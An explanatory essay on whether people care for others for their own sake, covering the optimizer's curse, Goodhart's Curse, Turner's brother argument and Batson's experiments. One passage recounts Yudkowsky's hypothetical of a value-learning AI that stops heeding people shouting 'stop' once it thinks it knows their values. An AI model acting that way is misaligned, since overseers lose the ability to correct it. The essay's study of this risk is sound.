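# Do people really care about each other? The evidence, and what it implies for learning human values from data

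## What it means to care about someone, and how care can fall short

People spend much of their lives doing things for one another, such as raising children, sitting up with the sick, sending money to strangers and helping friends move house. Philosophers have argued since Plato about why they do it, and especially about whether anyone ever does it for the other person's sake or everyone is after some benefit of their own, however well hidden. Since the second half of the twentieth century, psychologists and economists have tried to settle the question by experiment. It has recently become a practical question too, because engineers now build computer systems that learn what people value from records of what they do.

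A woman's brother rings her at two in the morning with a bad pain in his side. She drives him to the hospital and waits with him until it gets light. Perhaps she wants him to be well. But she may also have dreaded lying awake worrying about him, or facing their mother if she hadn't gone. She may hope he will lend her money again, as he did last year. She may enjoy being the one the family rings. Or she may simply think that sisters owe this to brothers, as they would owe it to a friend to return a borrowed book. Any of these motives could lead her to do the same thing, so a neighbour who saw her drive him to the hospital could not tell why she did it.

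### Wanting something for its own sake

The usual way to sort such motives is to ask what the person wants as an end. An instrumental desire is for something the person wants only because it leads to something else they want. An ultimate desire is for something the person wants as an end in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get it is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce a third desire, and so on down to the movement of her feet. The chain must start with an ultimate desire, or it would run in a circle or go back forever. An ultimate desire need not be an important one. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) gives the wish for bicycle paths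 to ride on as an example of an ultimate goal.

Psychological egoism is the thesis that every ultimate desire a person has is for that person's own benefit. Someone who holds this view can agree that the sister wants her brother treated, but would claim that she wants this only because she wants something for herself, such as relief or her mother's good opinion. An altruistic motive, by contrast, is an ultimate desire for another's good.

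As May (2011) points out in *Psychological Egoism*, the egoist makes a claim about all ultimate desires, while the defender of altruism makes a claim about only some. If one man lifts his heel off another's gouty toe because he wants the other man to be better off as an end in itself, egoism is false. Both sides could also be wrong, because people may have ultimate desires that are for nobody's benefit, such as to see an enemy ruined, to do their duty, or, in an example May takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, to have a chimpanzees' tea party held in a cathedral. A sister who drove to the hospital purely because sisters ought to would be a counterexample to egoism but not evidence for altruism. Batson and his co-authors therefore work with four kinds of motive: self-interest, altruism, the wish to benefit a group as such, and the wish to uphold a moral principle.

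An altruistic motive need not involve sacrifice. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket who rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat gives up nothing, and may still act entirely for the other person. There is good reason to leave sacrifice out of the definition, because some rewards of helping, such as a martyr's fame, grow with the sacrifice. Batson and Shaw (1991) observe in *Evidence for Altruism* that a large sacrifice therefore proves less about motive than it appears to. They also allow that people can mistake selfish motives for altruistic ones, or the reverse, so the sister's sincere account of why she got out of bed is evidence of her motive but not proof.

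Caring about a person involves more than an altruistic motive. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, notes that someone could come to want another's good through habit or whim, without any feeling for the person, the way people come to want money they will never spend. Someone who cares about a person is sad for him when he is miserable, and not just frustrated as when a plan fails. But the desire for another's good is easier to test than the feeling, and the dispute over egoism is mostly about the desire.

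### Several motives at once

A person has mixed motives when she does something for both altruistic and self-interested reasons. For example, a driver slows down near a playground because she does not want to hurt the children or be convicted of reckless driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016), which gives this example, describes her caution as both altruistic and self-interested. No single motive can be both, since each ultimate goal is a separate motive, but one person can easily have two motives, and she will feel the conflict when they favor different actions.

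This matters because finding a selfish motive doesn't rule out an unselfish one, though people often argue as if it did. The sister may want both her mother's approval and her brother's well-being, so discovering that she wants approval doesn't show whether she also cares about him. The encyclopedia's entry concedes that purely altruistic acts may never happen, since for all anyone knows some hidden self-interested motive is always present. But someone with a self-interested motive can still care about the other person, so the question is whether any of that concern remains after setting the other motives aside.

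A person can have that concern for others and still be unwilling to lose anything for their sake. The same entry distinguishes altruism in a weak sense, where the other's benefit is at least part of the motive, from altruism in a strong sense, where the person acts despite expecting to lose by it. Imagine a man who only does what is best for himself, but who is glad when it also helps his friends and acts partly for that reason. He is an altruist in the weak sense but never in the strong sense, and his friends would be right not to count on him when helping them isn't best for him.

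### Evolution and the pleasure of helping

Two arguments for egoism are common enough, and tempting enough, to need an answer before any evidence comes in.

One argument starts from biology and holds that kindness must be selfish underneath, because natural selection spreads genes that get themselves copied. But biologists define altruism by its effects on fitness (roughly, an organism's number of descendants), not by motive. An organism behaves altruistically in their sense when it lowers its own fitness and raises another's, which even an organism with no mind can do. An altruistic motive can also produce behavior that isn't altruistic in the biologist's sense, as the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson showed with parental care. A mother who wants her child to thrive, as an end, has an altruistic motive, but her help typically isn't biological altruism because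 it usually increases her own number of descendants. May gives the example of thirst: people may want water only because wanting it kept their ancestors alive to reproduce, but what they want is still water. Similarly, evolution may explain where the sister's desire came from, but we would still have to find out what the desire is for.

The other argument starts from the fact that helping feels good. In a story that May retells, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When told that he had just refuted himself, he replied that he had done it for his own peace of mind, because he would have had none all day if he had left the old sow worrying about them.

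The classic reply comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler observed that people enjoy eating food, but not swallowing stones, because they already have an appetite for food. Pleasure in getting something normally depends on having wanted it. Lincoln's peace of mind was at risk only because he cared what happened to the pigs, and a man indifferent to them could have walked on and slept well. Butler also answered the quicker argument that I must always act out of self-love, because whatever I want is my own desire and satisfying it is my own pleasure. If we spoke that way, nobody could act from anything else, and we would have no words to distinguish a cool calculation of advantage from a friendship for which a man "runs upon certain ruin". The psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi makes the same distinction, in a passage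 that *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* takes up, when he separates a person's own goals from goals for oneself. All of a person's goals are their own, but it does not follow that they are all for that person's benefit. Parents who save money so that their children will prosper after the parents die, for example, will not be there to enjoy the result.

Many philosophers have thought that Butler finished egoism off. He did not, and May, following Sober and Wilson, explains why. Some pleasures need no prior desire for an outside object: sugar just tastes nice, and relief from a headache is welcome for itself. More seriously, Butler's argument gets us only this much:

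desire for food → eating → pleasure

The egoist can accept every link and put one more in front:

ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

So the sister's relief when the surgeon comes out smiling shows that she wanted her brother to be all right, but not whether she wanted that for its own sake or because she expected to feel relieved. Butler's point is therefore not a refutation, but it still shows that satisfaction at having helped is no evidence that satisfaction was the goal.

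### Concern that can change course

Suppose two fathers are each paying for a daughter's chemistry lessons. One wants his daughter to flourish and thinks medicine would suit her, while the other wants his daughter to become a doctor. The fathers behave alike as long as their daughters enjoy their studies. Then, in the third year of medical school, both daughters are miserable, and both discover through a summer job that they love building boats. The first father learns something about what would help his daughter flourish, and he reluctantly stops encouraging her to pursue medicine. The second father still wants his daughter to become a doctor, so he sees her unhappiness and her love of boatbuilding as obstacles.

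Concern is correctable if it changes when the carer learns that they were wrong about what is good for the other person. In the terms above, the grumbling father's wish for his daughter to have a medical career was instrumental, because it depended on a belief about her and he gave it up when he stopped believing it.

The philosopher Milton Mayeroff argues in *On Caring* (1971) that this responsiveness is part of caring itself. The carer does something, checks whether it helped, and then continues or tries another way. He may be mistaken, so long as he is "open to correction". Mayeroff even denies that a father cares at all if he already "knows" his child completely. That seems too strong. A stubborn father may grieve over his daughter's misery without being able to see what causes it, and it would be odd to conclude that he feels nothing for her. Openness to correction is better treated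 as a quality that concern can have to different degrees.

Caring about someone is different from doing whatever she wants. Darwall argues that a person's good is what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her, and that this can differ from what she herself values or prefers. He gives the example of a depressed man who would rather stay in and sleep, though he knows an evening with friends would do him more good. A friend who cares about him has reason to coax him out. Darwall grants that helping people get what they value nearly always does them good. Their wishes are therefore excellent evidence of what is good for them, but still only evidence. A father who dropped every plan at his daughter's first complaint would be following her wishes, but might miss what is good for her.

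This makes correction harder to check than the boat-building case suggests. Darwall imagines a writer who happily believes that his novel has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two friends who care about him could agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him, and no further information would correct either of them.

### How care can be less than it seems

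Care can fall short in four ways. The motive may be something other than care, the picture of the other person may be wrong, the concern may extend to only a few people, or it may give way under temptation or power. A person can have any of these failings without the others, and different observations reveal each one.

To find out what someone ultimately wants, one has to see what she does when she can reach one possible goal without the other. Batson and Shaw tell a story about two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who has money. Her behaviour fits two explanations: she likes him, or she wants him to take her to a concert at the weekend. At lunchtime two tickets arrive from her father, and she walks past Frank and invites John, which suggests she wanted the concert. People drop an instrumental goal when they find an easier way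 to reach their ultimate goal, but they can't bypass the ultimate goal itself. For the sister, the test might be a neighbour who is a nurse and offers to take the brother in herself. If the sister wanted him treated, she will be glad of the offer, even if she comes along, but if she wanted credit for the rescue, she will be annoyed.

Batson has built a long series of experiments on this logic. Its weakness is that somebody has to think of the rival goal first. An observer who had never heard about the concert would have misjudged Suzie. Some desires are also hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic. The wish that *I* be the one to relieve my friend's suffering is partly about my friend and partly about me. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of the empirical work cites philosophers who conclude from such cases that the line between egoism and altruism is somewhat vague.

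Care can also fall short because the carer misunderstands the other person, even when her motives are good. The brother may have had this pain before, know that it is a panic attack, and have wanted company and a cup of tea. We can detect the error by comparing what the carer believes with what the other person says and chooses, and with how he gets on afterwards. What he says doesn't settle the matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone can wrongly believe that he is benefiting from another's efforts. How the carer responds to learning that she was wrong is more revealing. If her concern is correctable, she does something different next time. If she carries on as before, either she didn't take in the correction or she wanted something other than his good. Mayeroff's overprotective father is an example. Whatever he may think he is doing, he responds more to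 his own needs than to the child's need to grow. Until someone tells him he has misjudged the child, an observer can't distinguish him from any other parent who has made that mistake.

Concern can also be narrow even when it is real and well informed. Batson and colleagues report that people are more likely to feel sympathy and tenderness for friends, kin, people like themselves and people they feel responsible for, and they doubt that anyone can feel this way about an abstract category such as "the homeless". They describe a father who volunteers to organize a Little League baseball team because his daughter wants to play, and ask what is likely to happen to his motivation when her interest shifts to tennis. We can measure how far someone's concern extends by changing who is in need while keeping the need, the sacrifice required and the audience the same. If the sister would drive for her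 brother but not for the man across the landing, her concern is narrow, but that is no reason to doubt that she cares about her brother.

Finally, someone may care about a person but not help because they want something else more. An observer can test how strong the care is by making helping harder, or not helping more rewarding, until the person stops. If they stop only when helping becomes very hard or refusing very rewarding, this does not show that the altruistic motive was fake, only that it was weaker than a competing one. But if the sister stops helping as soon as nobody will hear of it, no competing motive has grown stronger, so it looks as if she was helping so that others would know.

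Power combines several of these tests. A person with complete power over another no longer needs the other's goodwill, and so has no more reason for any kindness that was a means to it. The powerful person also faces more temptation and hears fewer complaints, so mistaken beliefs about the other person can go uncorrected for years. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, bases an argument about imperfect values on such a case. He expects that if his brother, who cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way, became an all-powerful dictator, he would still bring about a future with a great deal in it for Turner.

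## The argument that imperfect care is good enough

Turner uses the case of his brother to argue against a claim that many people who worry about AI have made in some form. Suppose engineers give a very powerful system a nearly correct picture of what people value, and the system pursues that picture as hard as it can. According to the claim, almost nothing that people value would survive, because pursuing the picture that hard would lead to the outcomes it gets wrong. If that is true of machines, it should also be true of brothers, since their pictures of each other are never quite right either. The claim starts from a statistical effect unrelated to AI.

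### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A woman views several flats for a quarter of an hour each and takes the one that impressed her most. Her impressions are fair on average, as likely to be too gloomy as too rosy. The flat she takes may well be the best one, but it is also more likely than the others to have caught the afternoon sun when she visited, or to have been quiet because the neighbours were out. On average it will turn out worse than she expected, even though none of her impressions was biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

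*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Here, the surprise is a flat's true value minus her estimate of it. She picks the flat with the highest estimate, so her estimate for it is at least as high as her estimate for the flat that is really best. The true value of her pick is no higher than the best flat's. The surprise from her pick therefore can't be larger than the surprise from the best flat, which averages zero because her estimates are unbiased. So the surprise from her pick averages zero or less, and less than zero if she has any chance of picking wrongly.

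*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage saying that, when the options are equally good, the average disappointment is about 0.85 of the standard deviation of the errors (their typical size) with three options and about twice it with thirty. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They corrected their figures (2007) after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published.

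Someone who is disappointed by her choice may still have made the best one open to her. The statistician Andrew Gelman insists on this in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where the curse is that the chooser expects too much. If all her estimates are equally noisy and she knows nothing else about the flats, she should still take the one she liked most, but expect less of it.

### A raffle with too many widgets

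The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Turner illustrates this with a raffle whose winner may pick one prize. One prize is a book worth 10 to the winner, and all the others are widgets worth 1 each. She sees only estimates of these values, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget.

With a single widget she is fairly safe. It looks better than the book only if its error exceeds the book's by more than 9. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.12, so a gap of 9 is a fluke of 2.18 standard deviations, which happens about 1.45% of the time. But every further widget is another chance of a fluke. Working the sum through for larger raffles, and assuming that all the errors are independent and normally distributed, gives these figures:

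| Number of widgets | Chance that some widget looks best | Average true value of the prize she takes | Chance that a widget still looks best after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45% | 9.9 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 13% | 8.8 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 68% | 3.8 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1.0 | 11% |

She almost always chooses a widget when a thousand are available. She would have done far better by refusing to look at any.

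The last column shows what happens if she follows the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed, which is to treat each estimate as a piece of evidence and combine it with what she already knew about such prizes. When both the errors and the true values follow normal curves, the rule is:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

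Suppose she knows that prizes at raffles like this one are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. For the book α is 0.9, so an estimate of 10 comes down only to 9.5. For a widget α is 0.36, so an estimate of 14 comes down to 8.2. A widget's estimate would have to be 17.5 to match the book's after adjustment. Even with a thousand widgets, the chance of a mistake falls to about 11%, although her assumed average of 5 is far too high for widgets. She could do better by noticing that her thousand widget estimates cluster around 1 and adjusting each one towards 1 instead of 5.

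The remedy depends on her knowing roughly how prizes vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that revising the estimates removes the average disappointment and leads to choices at least as good as before, but only if the chooser's prior beliefs match the way the true values came about. If she wrongly believed that raffle prizes have a standard deviation of 40, she would shrink her widget estimates by only about 1% and would again pick a widget more than 99% of the time.

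### Goodhart's Curse

Something similar happens when people pursue a measure instead of the thing it measures. IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse measure of useful work. The general rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, combined this law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's Curse.

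Let V be what people really value, and let U be a machine's learned estimate of V. Even if U is right on average, a search for the option with the highest U tends to pick one where U is higher than V. This overestimate can arise without malice, because it comes from the selection itself, and it grows as the search covers more options.

Yudkowsky argues that it isn't enough to have the machine treat U as an estimate of V and keep learning, because somebody still has to define what the machine is estimating, and hard optimization will exploit any mistake in the definition. Suppose the definition ultimately amounts to "whatever human brains maximally want". A young system has little information about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence and leaves the cat alone when they tell it to. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and calculates that brains maximally want heroin. By then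 it has nothing more to learn about its target, so people shouting "stop!" no longer change its estimate.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse occurs, and he describes a case in which it does little harm. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution and go up and down together, then picking the highest value of the one we can see is the best way to get a high value of the one we can't. We get less than we expected, but probably still a lot.

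*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways in which a measure can fail when someone optimizes for it, and two of them help explain the difference. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. This happens with any imperfect measure, and the raffle is an example. In extremal Goodhart, pursuing a high score leads to conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, an anemometer may be accurate in ordinary weather but read far too low in a hurricane stronger than it was designed for. Discounting noisy estimates works well against lucky errors, but it does little for someone who doesn't know that her instrument stops working above a certain wind speed.

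A man who becomes dictator of everything is in an extreme situation, far from the ordinary family life in which he got to know his sibling. He learned everything he knows about his sibling from events like dinners, quarrels and birthdays.

### Turner's brother

Turner wrote his essay in August 2022. When he published it, he warned that he now found the presentation "somewhat confused" and that he had since come to better understand where the usual way of thinking about AI alignment goes wrong. He published it anyway because he thought something was better than nothing. Most of the essay is a dialogue between Turner and an imagined Yudkowsky, and Turner says the real Yudkowsky might not endorse the lines written for him.

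Turner argues against the view that strong optimization destroys everything of value unless the optimizer's values are exactly right. He holds that his brother's care is imperfect, and that a future with his brother as a superintelligent dictator would still be worth a lot to Turner, though it might be bad for other reasons. These two claims and the view can't all be true, and Turner concludes that the view is wrong.

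The logic is sound, and one real brother of this kind would refute a claim about every imperfection. But it is doubtful that anyone careful makes so strong a claim. One reader pointed out that Goodhart's Curse is an informal statement and was never meant to cover every difference greater than zero. The reader argued that two humans are practically identical compared with all the minds there could be, and that if engineers could give a machine values as close to ours as one brother's are to another's, they should do it at once and accept the small loss. The trouble, on this view, is that nobody knows how to get anywhere near that close. If the reader is right, Turner has shown that some errors are small enough to live with, but not that the errors engineers are likely to make are among them.

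The word "value" is also imprecise. Yudkowsky's account of Goodhart's Curse predicts high regret, meaning a large gap between the outcome the optimizer brings about and the best one it could have achieved. An all-powerful brother might give Turner a thousand happy years when a million were possible. By that measure the regret would be enormous, but Turner would still have a great deal to be grateful for. So his hopeful forecast is consistent with high regret, though it contradicts the stronger claim that the future would be close to worthless.

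#### Refusing a search that misleads

In the dialogue, Turner mostly reverses the roles. He imagines growing very old and very clever himself, and asks whether some flaw in how he cares about his brother would then lead him to ruin his brother's life. He is confident that it would not. He admits that if he rated a "trillion zillion" plans for improving himself and adopted the top-rated one, the optimizer's curse would apply, and he might end up worse off than if he had done nothing. But he knows this, so he wouldn't choose a plan that way.

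This is sensible, and the raffle supports it. A winner who knows about noisy widgets can discount them, look at fewer of them, or ask someone who has owned one. A person who cares about his brother doesn't have to search for the plan that scores highest on his own idea of his brother's happiness.

It does change what the example shows, though. The original claim was about what happens when somebody optimizes an imperfect picture extremely hard. If Turner's care survives because he declines to optimize that hard, the claim may still be true, but he has given a reason to think that a powerful and imperfect carer can avoid the outcome it describes. Yudkowsky himself had suggested "mild optimization" as one possible way to do this. When the imagined Yudkowsky brings this up, Turner asks what "powerful enough search" is supposed to mean, and why anyone should expect to meet minds that search in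 the fatal way. Those are fair questions, and the dialogue doesn't answer them. But refusing bad searches takes some knowledge of which searches are bad, and the winner who misjudges how much prizes vary believes that she is already being careful.

#### "It was selected for"

The imagined Yudkowsky finds it unremarkable that a man cares about his brother. He says evolution favoured people who helped their kin, and over many generations it built the complicated machinery that makes such care feel simple from the inside. Turner answers that this explains how the machinery got there but not how it works. If someone asks why your car is so fast, you don't explain it by saying that it has just been to the garage and that garages that don't make cars faster go out of business.

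Turner is right that care can work without being perfect. Whatever the mechanism is, it lets people direct their motivation at what somebody else wants, well enough to be useful in a world very unlike the one in which it evolved. Turner counts billions of examples every day. But he can't describe the mechanism either, so it's hard for him to argue from its success in people that it would keep working in a mind a million times more capable.

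### How he could know what he would do

Turner's evidence for his forecast is introspection. He imagines himself in the situation and sees what he would choose.

One reader objected that Turner can't learn what he needs to know by introspection. The reader suggested that when Turner looks inward, he finds that he would switch to what his brother wanted if he noticed he was pursuing something else. But he would have to notice the difference using the same imperfect picture of his brother that might be leading him astray, so he could check repeatedly, find no difference, and still be wrong.

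Turner replied that his question was factual and that the answer could in principle be no. He was asking whether he would bring about good outcomes by his brother's values if he were very powerful and very clever. He then returned to the case where his brother has the power. In that case, the true values are Turner's own, which he can access, and the proxy is his brother's model of them. He still predicted a good future, and added that he could ask his brother to introspect as well.

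The change helps a little, because Turner is a better judge of what would be good for himself than of what would be good for his brother. But he is now predicting how someone else would act in circumstances nobody has ever been in. The reader granted that the prediction might be true but denied that introspection could establish it, and gave the example of one's five-year-old self. A five-year-old may have definite beliefs about the adult he will become and be wrong about most of them, and going from a human being to a superintelligence is presumably a bigger change than growing from five to thirty-five.

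Another reader argued that we can predict someone's behaviour only in situations similar to those we have already seen, and that a superintelligent brother's situation would be too different. What we have seen is consistent with many ways he might behave, and what he did would depend on tendencies that ordinary life never brings out. The reader expected even a tenfold increase in mental power to make Turner do "something really bad" to his brother, but the argument doesn't support that prediction. If past behaviour tells us little about what such a person would do, it is no better a guide to a catastrophe than to a happy outcome. The objection does, however, undermine Turner's initial confidence.

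### Care that nobody can contest

One reader replied in the comments that Turner's considerate way of caring about his brother came from thousands of years of people caring for each other badly and hearing objections, rather than from evolution or private reflection. The people being cared for complained, left, fought back and wrote books about it, and because they had some power, they could often make the carers listen. The reader predicted that a medieval or Stone Age person with unlimited power would make his loved ones miserable. Some ideology or idea about what they ought to want would take hold of him, and he wouldn't change course when they protested. The reader thought the same of most pairs of people today who sincerely believe they love each other.

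A thirteenth-century king might adore his daughter and be certain that she will burn in hell forever if she marries a heretic, so he shuts her up in a convent. This is consistent with loving her, because given what he believes, it would be monstrous to let her go. An ordinary king has to deal with her mother's family, the abbess, and the chance that the girl will escape, but an all-powerful king could do whatever he believed would guarantee her salvation.

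Another participant thought the king's new intelligence would help, and expected that even Stone Age people, if they understood in plain physical terms what they were doing, would mostly do kind things for their families, such as giving them plenty of resources. In this participant's view, Stone Age people did worse than we do because they were less educated and less well fed, and they needed better information more than moral philosophy. The first reader answered that ideas of what is good for people have often been terrible in themselves, and that scaling them up would have been a catastrophe. Neither offered evidence beyond general impressions of history. The king's case suggests that whether intelligence helps depends on the kind of mistake he is making. A cleverer king may find out that he is wrong about a matter of fact, such as whether there is a hell, but if he thinks that an obedient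 life is simply better for her than a free one, it is much less clear what he could discover that would change his mind.

The reader's point about power doesn't depend on the forecasts about cavemen. In ordinary life, a carer gets corrected partly because the other person can leave. Turner has seen his brother's care only under that condition, which his thought experiment removes. Experiments and history provide limited evidence about what people do when they gain power over others.

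### Perfect in the sense that counts

Turner assumes that his brother's care is imperfect. The reader who had attacked Turner's introspection suggested that this might be false in the sense that matters. Someone's care can be perfect even if he makes mistakes now, provided the mistakes go away as he becomes better informed and more intelligent. His care is then aimed at the right thing, and he lacks only knowledge. The reader added that evolution could more easily have produced a wish of the form "let him have what he values" than a copy of everything he values, because the wish is much simpler.

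This is correctable concern, like that of the father who gave up on medical school for his daughter once he saw that she would rather build boats. If most human care is like his, Turner's example shows that the demand for perfection is easier to meet than it sounds, and doesn't refute it. Someone can meet the demand while being wrong about nearly every detail.

That would support Turner's forecast, though not his argument for it. But the system in Yudkowsky's heroin story was also correctable, up to a point. It accepted correction while it was uncertain, and stopped once it had found out everything its definition told it to find out. A brother who wants Turner to have "what he values" also has to interpret that phrase. It could mean what Turner says he values, what he chooses, what he would choose after long thought, or what makes him visibly content. While the brother has only ordinary power,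 these mostly agree, and Turner can complain when they don't. If the brother had unlimited power, they could differ greatly, and by then he might feel sure which one he had meant all along. So a carer's concern would have to stay correctable even after the carer had become confident.

Even then there is a difficulty, which another reader raised in a question to Turner. Suppose you become far cleverer than your brother. He can't follow your advice well enough to judge whether it would help him, but he will take it if you say it would. Would you advise him? His agreement would no longer be much of a check on you, since it would rest on his trust in you rather than his own judgement. And if your advice shaped what he came to want, his later contentment wouldn't be much of a check either.

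### Other human hearts

Turner treats it as absurd that his brother's small errors would be fatal. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks what follows if we take that possibility seriously. He begins from Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile, so that a future shaped by anything other than detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the inhabitants of the future have lost their capacity for boredom and replay one perfect experience forever. In another, people live inside machines that give them wonderful experiences and no contact with reality. Carlsmith observes that some of his friends favour futures like these. If they still would after reflection, then on Yudkowsky's view they are as dangerous to everything he values as a machine that would turn the universe into paperclips.

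The best argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree on the cases people ordinarily meet, but a search over everything physically possible reaches cases far outside that range, where they disagree. Nothing in this argument is specific to machines. He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which moral outlooks are like train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split toward opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, read the same blogs and think in much the same style. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

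The problem gets worse when people are partial to themselves. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, they will want different futures however much biology they share. The argument also applies to my own future self. Reading a book or falling in love may slightly change anyone's values, so on the strictest view I could trust only my present self with the future. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to anyone, including Yudkowsky. He presents it as where the premises tend to lead unless something counters them.

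One thing that might stop them is the possibility that most people would come to want much the same things if they thought long and well enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that the differences between people may be too small for the argument to apply. But then its supporters would have to say how large a difference must be, because the argument as usually stated sets no lower limit.

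Turner and Carlsmith therefore approach the same conditional from opposite ends. If small errors in values are fatal under extreme optimization, then nearly anyone's brother would be a catastrophe with that much power. Turner is sure that his own brother would not be, so he rejects the premise. Someone more sure of the premise would have to accept the conclusion about the brother. Carlsmith is closer to Turner. He thinks a great many humans with such power would do far better than a paperclip machine, and he is wary of giving the question too much weight. People have never had identical values, and they live together tolerably because nobody has unlimited power, so nobody has to find out what anyone would do with it. One of his readers made a related point about population. A world of eight billion people has far more people who don't share my exact values than a world of 800 million, and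 it gives me a smaller share of the power, but I am probably no worse off in it.

In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith says that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility also predict disastrous divergence between one human and another, and even within one person over time. Where that prediction seems implausible, he asks what makes AI different, and he accepts the answer that AIs differ from humans psychologically much more than humans differ from one another. He thinks we should worry about humans too where the prediction seems right. So even if someone's brother would be a kind dictator, that wouldn't settle how exact an AI's values need to be, which depends on what the AI is for and how its training has shaped it.

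### What evidence could settle

The three statements in Turner's trilemma logically can't all be true, and the optimizer's curse is a theorem. Nearly everything else in the dispute is an empirical question.

Turner assumes that his brother cares about him for Turner's own sake. Whether he does is an empirical question that psychologists have studied for decades. How imperfect such care is, and whether it improves when the carer learns he was wrong, are also empirical questions. The answers determine whether his brother's care counts as a flawed copy of Turner's values or as a sound wish combined with some bad information.

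The forecast about the dictator is empirical too, but nobody can run that experiment. The nearest evidence comes from people with ordinary minds and limited power over others, and it is weaker evidence about minds closer to a superintelligence. The claim that Turner set out to refute is also empirical and hard to test. Whether a slightly wrong picture of someone's good would make their life slightly worse or worthless depends on how the picture and the good are related far outside anyone's experience. The mathematics of noisy estimates doesn't determine that relationship, and neither Turner nor the readers who argued with him had measured it.

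## Whether another's good is ever wanted for its own sake

For much of the twentieth century, most social scientists were psychological egoists and would have doubted that Turner's brother cares about Turner for Turner's own sake. C. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, has spent about four decades testing egoism with experiments.

Batson began with an old idea, which Thomas Aquinas and Adam Smith held, that people help because another person's trouble moves them. They may feel personal distress, which means being upset, alarmed or anxious oneself, or empathic concern, which means feeling sympathetic, tender or compassionate towards the other person. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern produces an altruistic motive. Under this hypothesis, people who feel no concern may still help for selfish reasons.

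Few people dispute that concern and helping go together. In a 1990 experiment, students heard about a young woman with two separate problems and imagined how she felt about one of them. This made them more willing to help her, but only with that problem. An egoist can accept this and say that concern changes what helping is worth to the helper. Perhaps concern is painful and helping relieves the pain. Perhaps people expect to feel more ashamed if they walk away from someone they feel sorry for, or prouder if they help.

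Batson tells these possibilities apart the way Frank found out about Suzie and the concert. He lets people get the selfish benefit without helping, and sees whether those who feel concern still help. In 1991, Batson and Shaw counted more than 20 such experiments, each testing one or more of the benefits that egoists had suggested.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Thomas Hobbes, who thought that all giving is self-interested, was once asked why he had given money to a beggar. He answered that the gift relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). If Hobbes was right about his motive, he could also have relieved his distress by walking away, without giving any money.

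In 1981 Batson and his colleagues gave students a chance to get away from someone who was suffering. Each student watched what she thought was live video of another student, Elaine, doing a task while getting electric shocks at random moments. It was actually a recording, and Elaine was working for the experimenters. Elaine seemed to find the shocks hard to bear, and after the second trial she told Martha, the assistant, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. Martha suggested that the student watching might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would.

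The experimenters told some students that if they refused, they would have to watch Elaine through eight more trials, and told others that they could leave. They also showed each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half saw answers much like those they had given some weeks before, and half saw very different ones. People usually feel more concern for someone who resembles them, so Batson used the similar answers to produce high concern and the different ones to produce low concern.

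These are the shares of students who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to go | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them (low concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them (high concern) | 91% | 82% |

The students in the top row behaved as Hobbes would expect. Most took Elaine's place if they would otherwise have had to watch her suffer, but most left if they could. Nearly all the students in the bottom row took her place, even when they were free to leave. Each cell had only eleven students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person, but the difference between 18% and 91% is eight people, which is hard to attribute to chance.

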